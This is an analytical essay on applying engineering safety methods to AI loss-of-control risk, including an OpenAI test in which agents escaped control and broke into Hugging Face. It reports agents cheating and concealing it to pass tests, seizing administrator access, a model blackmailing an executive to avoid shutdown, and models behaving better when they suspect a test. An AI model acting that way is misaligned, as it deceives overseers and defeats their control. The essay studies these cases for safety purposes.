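OpenAI's follow-up experiment gives some support to both readings. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. The setting therefore matters a great deal, but the tendency came from the models, and developers need to run some tests without the commercial safeguards. For a safety engineer, a rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another, as Littlewood and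 Strigini found for ordinary software.

Security specialists have focused on the people involved. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance, and to missed warnings. This explanation is compatible with the other two, since better-designed tasks, different training or a decision to stop the test in June might each have prevented the break-in.

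Choosing between these explanations matters more for predicting the next incident. If faulty tests were mostly to blame, developers can repair them. If training made the agents generally willing to break rules when stuck, the same thing could happen wherever an agent has a difficult job and enough access. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the most helpful questions: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

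### Models that recognise a test

Experiments should be a better source of data than accidents, because researchers can repeat them and count every trial. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, measured how often models took "covert actions", such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. Across 26 evaluations, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of trials. The researchers then trained it to reason about written rules against such behaviour, and the rate fell to 0.4%.

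That is a large improvement, but the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. In experiments that varied this awareness, models took fewer covert actions when they thought they were being tested and more when they didn't. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from the models recognising tests more often.

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 had access to the email of an invented company, where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, the model had to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This comparison is less controlled than the one by Apollo and OpenAI because the model's own conclusions determined the groups,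 and whatever made a run seem real might also have made blackmail more likely.

Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if it behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 1% of the time when it thinks it is a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.9%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 99% of tests, they will measure about 1.2%, even though the successor still misbehaves 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real.

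A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer describes the same danger in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.) A flat tyre on a moving car is an evident failure because the driver soon notices it, while a flat spare is a hidden failure because she discovers it only when she needs it. Training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to be honest, or it may only teach it to pass the tests, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

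In ExploitGym, however, the agents behaved badly even though they knew they were being tested and had read the paper describing the test. They wanted a passing score, so knowing about the test gave them a reason to cheat and to hide the cheating. A developer can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always worse than test behaviour, because the direction of the error depends on what the model thinks the testers will reward.

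### What a rate would require

Calculating a failure rate from the 700 agents that attacked also requires the number that could have attacked. METR says only that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, because the company withheld some figures as commercially sensitive. The 700 would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents but less than 1% of 90,000.

Neither percentage would predict much, because the agents did not act independently. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Without the board, perhaps none of them would have reached Hugging Face. It may be more sensible to count this as one failure in one test than as 700 failures by 700 agents. Nuclear analysts can count reactor-years, but nobody has settled on an equivalent for AI agents. Possible units include tasks, hours of work and separate deployments, and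 each would give a different failure rate.

OpenAI has already searched millions of past runs for signs of misbehaviour, so it could supply better figures by publishing how many runs it searched, how many incidents of each kind it found, and how often its search missed known cases. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to make such counts in training data. These investigators could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappeared, which would help distinguish a faulty test from a learned habit.

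Without common reporting rules, the counts would still be hard to compare between companies. California requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that the Hugging Face attack injured anyone. The state also requires reports of some deception, but a company could argue that fooling an imagined scorer is not deceiving the developer. Nuclear plants, by contrast, have to report the loss of a safety function even if nobody was in danger.

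Outside investigators also depend on the company's cooperation. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions that METR could examine, and it could remove confidential information from the report. METR says the removals hid nothing else important to its conclusions, and it praises OpenAI's openness. But it acknowledges that it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. METR had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in that model's analysis but was not confident it would have detected them.

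Even with complete records, an engineer would need a model of how incidents could lead to a disaster. The engineer could start with a modest loss, such as OpenAI no longer being able to decide what runs on its own machines. On 19 July agents already had administrator control of one cluster. The engineer would need to work out what else the agents would have had to disable before staff could no longer shut them down, and estimate how likely that was. Shutdown drills would supply some of the figures. The resulting score would be rough, but it would mean much the same thing as a nuclear precursor score.

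The July records cover little of the event tree that leads to human extinction. The agents would have had to survive outside OpenAI, obtain computing power there, withstand efforts by companies and governments to remove them, and somehow turn that position into a worldwide catastrophe. Suppose one analyst gives everything after the July break-in a one in 1,000 chance, and another gives it one in a billion. Their scores for the same event differ by a factor of a million. They can learn a great deal from the July records about how agents get out of a test, but very little about which estimate is right.

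## Deciding what to do without a probability

Engineers often have to act before anyone can settle a disagreement like this. The company, for example, must decide whether to let its coding agent delete files next week.

### Rating control instead of likelihood

Under the US military's safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, engineers normally rate a hazard by the severity and probability of the possible accident. For software, they replace probability with a rating of how much control the software has and whether anything could intervene in time, because determining the chance that a software function will fail is "difficult at best" and can't be done from past data. They combine this rating with severity to get an index from 1 to 5, and must do the most rigorous work on software rated 1.

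The last column below gives the index for a catastrophic accident, meaning one that could cause a death or at least $10 million of damage.

| Control category | What the software does | Example for the coding agent | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts with no possibility of safe intervention in time | It can delete every backup in four minutes, and staff check alerts every 15 | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts, but leaves time for independent safeguards to intervene | Every deletion waits an hour while a separate program checks it | 1 |
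| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | An engineer approves each deletion, and two other systems can block it | 2 |
| 4. Influential | Supplies information for decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | It suggests old files to delete | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | Controls nothing related to safety and supplies no information about it | It drafts the office newsletter | 5 |

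At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. At index 2 they can skip analysing the code, and at index 3 they can skip the design as well. Delaying deletions by an hour makes the company safer, but the agent stays at index 1 and the required work doesn't change. If the worst loss were between $1 million and $10 million, the same delay would move the agent from index 1 to index 2.

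The category depends on the whole response time, including the time taken to decide to stop. In November 2026 OpenAI said it could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company's target in August was to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. An agent that needs four minutes to delete the backups would still be in category 1, because it could finish before anyone gave the order.

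The required analysis is also a problem because nobody can read a trained model's billions of numerical settings the way engineers can read the code that delays deletions. If the work for index 1 is incomplete, the program must record the software's contribution to risk as high. A manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. If nobody knows how to do the work, the company would have to accept a high risk or give the agent less control. It can make that decision without guessing how often the agent misbehaves.

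The index doesn't measure risk, though. *JS-SSA-IG Rev. B* (2018), a military guide to applying the standard, describes the work as a way to gain confidence in the software. Engineers must look separately for the software causes of each hazard. The index is also the same for extinction as for a $10 million loss.

### How much risk is acceptable

Careful analysis still leaves some risk, and someone has to decide whether it is too much. A risk threshold is the level above which action is required. One of the first people to propose such levels for nuclear power was Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. Khlaaf and Myers West quote his recommendation that the upper limit be a one in 10,000 chance of death per person per year, about the same as the risks of routine living. His design target was one in 100 million. (The quotation also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per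 million people, which would be one in ten million.)

In a country of 100 million people, the upper limit would allow 10,000 deaths a year and the design target would allow one. These are limits on individual risk, one person's chance of dying in a year. Engineers also set limits on societal risk, the chance of a single event that kills many people.

Extinction shows why both are needed. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying that way equals the chance of the event. An individual limit of one in 10,000 a year would therefore permit nearly a 1% chance of extinction per century, which few people would accept. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is about one in 20,000 a year. That is within Starr's upper limit but about 5,000 times his design target, so two people could accept the same forecast and disagree about whether the risk is tolerable.

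For a single protective function, such as an emergency stop, engineers use safety integrity levels. IEC 61508 sets these failure rates:

| Level | Rarely used function: chance of failure each time | Constantly used function: chance of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
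| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Suppose the company expects to need the agent's emergency stop once a year and will tolerate one failure to stop it in 500 years. The stop may then fail at most once in 500 attempts, which is level 2. But the calculation depends on how often the agent will need stopping, which nobody knows. The company could choose a pessimistic figure and revise it later.

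British safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, a standard engineers call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

This test can work without a precise probability. Suppose a lockout would cost $20 million, and storing backups where the agent can't reach them would prevent it for $50,000 a year. The storage pays for itself if the annual chance of a lockout is at least one in 400. If a cost is "grossly disproportionate" when it exceeds ten times the benefit, the company must buy the storage unless the chance is below one in 4,000, so it only has to judge whether the chance is below that figure. The method is less helpful for extinction, because people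 disagree about what price, if any, to put on the loss.

### Who sets the threshold

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody can say whether an AI system is safe enough until society has decided how much risk to accept for its benefits. Starr thinks technical experts in a democracy should measure the risk and leave that decision to others. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies have taken over the decision even though they have an interest in the answer. They also reject average human performance as a threshold for military AI, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do.

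OpenAI sets its own thresholds in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could create unprecedented new routes. To qualify for full tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI put undermining safeguards and autonomous replication in a separate research category because they did not yet meet these criteria. Requiring risks to be measurable may delay safeguards against those that are hardest to measure.

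Khlaaf and Myers West are right that a company shouldn't decide alone how much danger to impose on strangers. But if a legislature set a limit on deaths per year from loss of control, nobody could show whether a model met it. The legislature could instead vote on a requirement that an inspector can check, such as how quickly a hospital must be able to stop an AI agent that changes patients' records.

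In December 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. OpenAI says society should set these limits but doesn't say how anyone would enforce them. It would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that different laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, so a legislature that adopted a limit based on perplexity would still depend on the developers' scores.

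### Precaution, worst cases and small steps

The precautionary principle has several versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Rio version would support restricting the coding agent before anyone has proved that it misbehaves. Under the Wingspread version, the company would have to show that the agent was safe before giving it access.

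Decision theorists have more exact rules. Suppose the company faces these gains and losses, with invented figures in millions of dollars:

| Option | The agent behaves | The agent tries to lock out its engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | +10 | −90 |
| Restricted access | +6 | −1 |
| No agent | 0 | 0 |

Under the maximin rule, the company picks the option with the least bad worst case, which here is having no agent. It would give up a possible $6 million to avoid a possible loss of $1 million, which seems too timid. Under the minimax regret rule, it compares each result with the best it could have done in the same circumstances, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Full access could fall short by $90 million, no agent by $10 million and restricted access by only $4 million, so the company would choose restricted access.

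The company can also ask how likely a lockout attempt would have to be to change its choice. Restricted access has the best average outcome if the chance is between about 4% and 86%, so two engineers who put it at 10% and 70% don't need to settle their disagreement before choosing it.

Testing in stages lets people gather evidence before going further. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before employees can use a model that has so far been limited to research, and another before its release. OpenAI trains its models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment.

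This approach assumes that the early stages are harmless and resemble the later ones. The July attack happened during testing, and a large training run may produce abilities that didn't appear in small ones. A company should therefore judge before each stage whether it could recover from the worst result.

### Stating how much nobody knows

A single probability can hide the difference between a well-studied risk and a guess. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes reporting that difference with two measures from an established branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

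Lohn's example is a die with three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank. The Belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might all have stars. Someone who assumed that the hidden sides resembled the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

An expert on AI can likewise divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn then combines the judgments of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and assign the rest to ignorance. The chance that neither has good evidence of a catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, so the combined Belief is 32%. Plausibility is 100%, because neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe.

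The result is very different if they assign the rest to "no catastrophe". Multiplying their figures then gives 3% for agreement on catastrophe, 68% for agreement on no catastrophe, and 29% for contradiction. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and rescales the other two figures, giving a Belief and a Plausibility of about 4%. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, giving a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

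The same estimates of 15% and 20% can therefore combine into a Belief of 32% or 3%, depending on what the experts meant by the remaining 85% and 80%. Asking them takes little effort, and it could show that some disputes are about the evidence against catastrophe rather than the evidence for it. Lohn notes that two groups whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 could have the same Belief.

The numbers still come from experts' judgement, and Lohn accepts that the different rules can give strange and conflicting results. His formula for converting the figures back into a probability divides the certainty of catastrophe by the total certainty either way. It would therefore give a probability of 100% for an expert who is 1% certain of a catastrophe and ignorant about the rest.

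Belief and Plausibility also do not determine what to do. Acting on Plausibility is close to using a worst-case rule, while acting on Belief means waiting for evidence. Someone who knows nothing about a subject must give every claim about it a Plausibility of 100%, including the claim that AI will cool the planet and wipe out humanity.

### When precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Releasing an AI model might cause a disaster, but holding it back might delay a medicine or leave a hospital's software open to attack. In the coding agent example, maximin favoured having no agent only because that option seemed to have no costs. If having no agent left a security flaw that cost the company $5 million, restricted access would be the maximin choice instead.

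Another objection concerns losses of unlimited size. Suppose someone claims that a program has a one in a trillion chance of preventing the births of 10 million billion future people. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, so a planner who counted future lives as much as present ones would let 9,000 people die to stop the program. Anyone could override this planner's other priorities by claiming that a larger number of lives was at risk. An opponent could claim that stopping the program carries the same tiny risk, and the calculation would then provide no basis for choosing.

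Defenders of precaution reply by limiting when it applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply maximin only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options (*A Core Precautionary Principle*, 2006). Those outcomes must also be realistic. Requiring a plausible mechanism rules out the story about cooling the planet, but not an agent that seizes administrator access, because agents have done that.

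But people can be wrong about which mechanisms are plausible, as the designers and operators at Moerdijk were. A company can guard against this by retesting its assumptions whenever the model or its permissions change.

Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a precaution must pass the same test as the activity it restricts, and that people should prefer the least burdensome precaution that works. Moving the backups out of the agent's reach passes easily, since it imposes little burden and creates no comparable danger. A worldwide halt to AI development is harder to judge, because opponents can describe realistic harms from a halt too. Judging it would require at least a rough comparison of the two dangers, which would bring back the disagreement about probability.

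### Safety cases for training runs

Developers have begun to set out such judgements in safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use these structured arguments to explain why their systems don't pose unacceptable risk. Similarly, an Anthropic policy quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) called for an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to "acceptable levels". The company has since rewritten the policy. Both approaches still require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable.

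On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The documents would cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors what the model does. 卜 describes the checks in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Each senior leader who reviews the case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. After a serious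 incident, the company would publish its findings.

The guidelines also call for tamper-proof records of agents' actions. A training run is easier to specify than a general-purpose product, because the developer chooses the machines, the tools and the network. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover deployment, where customers use the model in ways the developer can't foresee.

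In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the proposal a good list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. The blogger worries that a list covers only the dangers somebody has thought of, and argues that an attempt to misbehave should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons. This would also give analysts more precursors to study. The blogger would extend the veto to the board and technical staff.

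OpenAI's proposal calls for evidence and gives named officials the power to stop a run, which partly addresses Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about safety cases that exist in name only. It doesn't address their argument about democracy, because those officials all work for the developer.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will check specific claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged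 in September.

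## Whether attention to catastrophe displaces present harms

A company that spends a month writing a safety case for a training run could have spent that month checking whether its products treat people unfairly. Some critics think the whole field is wrong to prioritise catastrophe over present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

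*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues for putting present harms first. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. A threat as dramatic as extinction could therefore draw attention and resources away from mass surveillance, biased decisions and manipulation, which researchers have already documented. Richards and colleagues object to making extinction risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as the Center for AI Safety had proposed in May 2023, but they don't want research on it to stop.

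This worry combines four claims, which need different evidence:

- **Public concern:** people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms. An experiment can test this.
- **Research and money:** scientists and donors move away from present harms. Testing this requires figures over time and an estimate of what they would otherwise have done.
- **Regulation:** politicians legislate for future AI and neglect today's. The evidence would be in the bills they pass, drop and enforce.
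- **Engineering standards:** officials accept weaker checks because of talk about catastrophe. Someone would have to show that such talk influenced their decisions.

### What headlines do to public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter.

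The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower ratings of immediate harms, which participants thought were more likely than existential ones.

One result gives the critics some support. In the second study, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after adjustment for multiple tests. In the larger third study, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. A rough margin of error, calculated from the published p-value, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. This is good evidence against a large drop in concern, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

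Rating scales also don't require participants to choose between problems. Someone can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a legislator has to divide limited time between them. Asking people to divide $100 between the two problems would better test the critics' concern. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings in the first two studies, but they tested the distraction claim with the ratings. They also measured reactions to one set of headlines, which may differ from the effect of years of news coverage. Nobody seems to have published a replication yet.

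In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concludes cautiously from the experiments that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the study is evidence about individuals and does not show what happens to funding, regulation and institutions' agendas.

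Other research suggests that extinction does not dominate public concern. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) summarises earlier work in which most people worried more about concrete problems such as losing their jobs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy groups, report that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. If that is right, warning about extinction is a poor way to win public attention, and is unlikely to have drawn much of it away from other harms.

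### Papers and money

Researchers have to choose between problems, because they can't spend the same year studying both deceptive models and biased ones. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, found in searches up to November 2023. It sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that about two-thirds of the 383 papers proposed or tested practical remedies.

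The review is good evidence that most published safety research was not about extinction, but weaker evidence that nothing was displaced. It left out most preprints and the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place. Its search terms included "safe", "robust" and "align" but not "fair" or "bias", so it can't show whether research on discrimination shrank. Kasirzadeh herself still worries that talk of extinction can crowd out other approaches.

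*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) identified 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics among more than 100,000 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45% were purely about safety, 46% purely about ethics, and the rest were mixed. Safety research hadn't driven ethics out of these conferences, although two of the 12 specialise in the ethical and social side of AI.

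Roytburg and Miller also found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. The safety field may therefore have recruited its own researchers instead of taking them from ethics. But by the study's keyword count, about half of the authors with at least two papers had touched on both safety and ethics, so many researchers could presumably move from one to the other.

Counting papers also cannot show whether attention to extinction displaced work on present harms. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 900 of them on present harms, and later publishes 3,000 a year, 2,000 of them on present harms. The share has fallen from 90% to 67%, but the number has more than doubled. Whether any work was displaced depends on how many papers on present harms would have been published without the attention to extinction, which nobody can count.

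The clearest sign of a shift comes from AI companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, and paid less attention to bias. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance.

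That fits the displacement claim, but "alignment" in this study includes the training that makes a chatbot follow instructions. A company would do that work to sell the chatbot even if nobody worried about extinction. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because companies have little reason to publish evidence that their products harm people.

There is much less evidence about money. According to an AI-generated abstract of *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), civic safety initiatives, including both groups worried about present harms and groups worried about extinction, receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding. If the figure is roughly right, either side would gain more from a tiny share of the money spent on building AI than from everything the other side has. The figure doesn't show whether donors have moved money between the two sides.

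### Whether politicians looked away

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument from the popular press and give it two premises. One is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue for regulating themselves.
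- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians aim their proposals at future AI.

The other premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They find most of the links weak. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Technology executives are prominent in the debate, but tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in debates about their industries, where they usually played down the risks. Companies could use distant dangers to avoid questions about current products, but this would be risky because frightened politicians might regulate them sooner.

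Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised models. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept there may be some trade-offs.

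Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so this isn't a neutral verdict. A bigger weakness is that the examples show only that politicians still act on present harms. They might have done more if they had heard less about extinction.

Laws since then suggest that legislators don't have to pick one kind of harm. California followed its deepfake bills with SB 53, the 2025 law on catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act covers both kinds. It sets rules for AI used in decisions such as hiring, and it places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The code of practice for those developers covers loss of control. But a regulator may not have enough inspectors to enforce both sets of rules, so work on catastrophic risk could still take enforcement money away from present harms even if the law addresses both.

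Concern about catastrophe has had more influence on international meetings. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes how loss of control went from a fringe concern to a mainstream political priority in under three years. At the UK's 2023 summit, twenty-eight countries signed a declaration that raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and governments later agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the summit emphasised existential risk, but compare it to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss to others. That is a fair defence as long as others are dealing with AI's other harms.

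### Whether talk of extinction loosens military standards

Khlaaf and Myers West blame talk of existential risk and an arms race with China for weaker checks on military AI. They answer the arms-race argument well by pointing out that Starr proposed his limits on nuclear risk during a real arms race with the Soviet Union, so military rivalry doesn't oblige a country to lower its standards. They also quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations. They fear that lax military standards could spread to civilian systems, because each sector sets precedents for the other.

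Fear of existential risk and the desire to win an arms race are separate motives that can support opposite policies. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has a reason to slow its development. They would want to speed it up only if they also believed something else, such as that a rival will build the technology anyway and would be more dangerous with it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that fear of losing control could instead give rival countries a selfish reason to agree to a moratorium.

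Commercial pressure could also weaken standards even if nobody talked about extinction. In *The AI Safety Paradox*, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) reviewed 333 sources for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that supports engineering safety. They found that pressure to deploy untested technology quickly "can displace both governance and assurance".

Procurement records could help separate these causes. If officials justified waiving a hazard analysis by writing that China was ahead or that a deadline was close, concern about extinction was probably not the cause. If they wrote that only rapid adoption could prevent an AI catastrophe, Khlaaf and Myers West would have the evidence they need.

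Their complaint that "safety" has lost its engineering meaning is easier to accept, but this too has several causes. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the word's meaning has widened to include harms such as damage to mental wellbeing. They see both benefits and drawbacks in the change, and don't say whether it is an improvement overall.

### A low priority can still be a hazard

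Even if critics were right about all four kinds of displacement, engineers could still analyse loss of control, because a risk's priority doesn't determine whether it can be analysed. Richards and colleagues note that people spend relatively little on preventing an asteroid strike because they consider other problems more pressing. Yet astronomers can estimate the risk of a strike far better than anyone can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe.

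How well an engineer can analyse a scenario does affect its priority, however. If a month's work produces nothing that anyone can build or test, the month would be better spent on something else. This is a stronger objection to studying a worldwide takeover than to studying a lockout at one company. It can also apply to work on present harms. Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint that engineers often can't act on calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" because they are too vague.

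Richards and colleagues argue that putting extinction first may weaken efforts against known harms, but that putting known harms first doesn't weaken efforts against extinction. Limited time can't explain this difference, since work on bias also takes time away from work on loss of control.

Some argue that AI would have to pass several checkpoints before it could threaten humanity, such as a fully automated economy or control of weapons of mass destruction, and that people dealing with present problems could intervene at each one. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligent system might manipulate people or markets to get past the later checkpoints. That reply assumes a system with extraordinary abilities, but there is reason to doubt a neat division between present and future harms even without one. Hugging Face lost private data in July 2026 because OpenAI's agents escaped their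 operators' control and broke in.

### Controls that serve both purposes

The Hugging Face attack suggests a practical way around the dispute, which is to start with controls that help against both kinds of harm. Kasirzadeh recommends several that might, including a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation, tests of how well systems resist attack, and tools for monitoring them after release. Some controls are much easier to share than others:

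| Control | Against present harms | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Records that the AI system can't edit | Show how a bank's software reached its loan decisions | Show what an agent deleted |
| Reports of near misses | Reveal a medical program that often suggests the wrong dose | Reveal agents that keep getting around their restrictions |
| Narrow permissions | Limit how much private data can leak | Limit what an agent can change |
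| Removing bias from training data | Can make decisions fairer | May do nothing |
| Not publishing a model for download | Can make outside scrutiny harder | Lets the developer shut down its copies |

Swoboda and colleagues give removing bias from training data as an example of a possible trade-off, since it might have no effect on existential risk. Limits on open release can create a direct conflict. Richards and colleagues accept that such limits make sense for preventing an AI system from spreading beyond human control, but the limits could also get in the way of rules meant to make AI more transparent or prevent monopolies.

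A law that covers only the largest models may miss a small program that screens job applicants. Newsom made a similar objection to the bill he vetoed.

Many present harms also happen while people are fully in control. A bank can switch off loan software that discriminates, but it may not want to if the software is profitable. Coldicutt and colleagues describe other harms that occur far from the finished product, such as the exploitation of data labellers and data centres' use of scarce drinking water. Being able to stop an AI agent faster wouldn't help with any of these.

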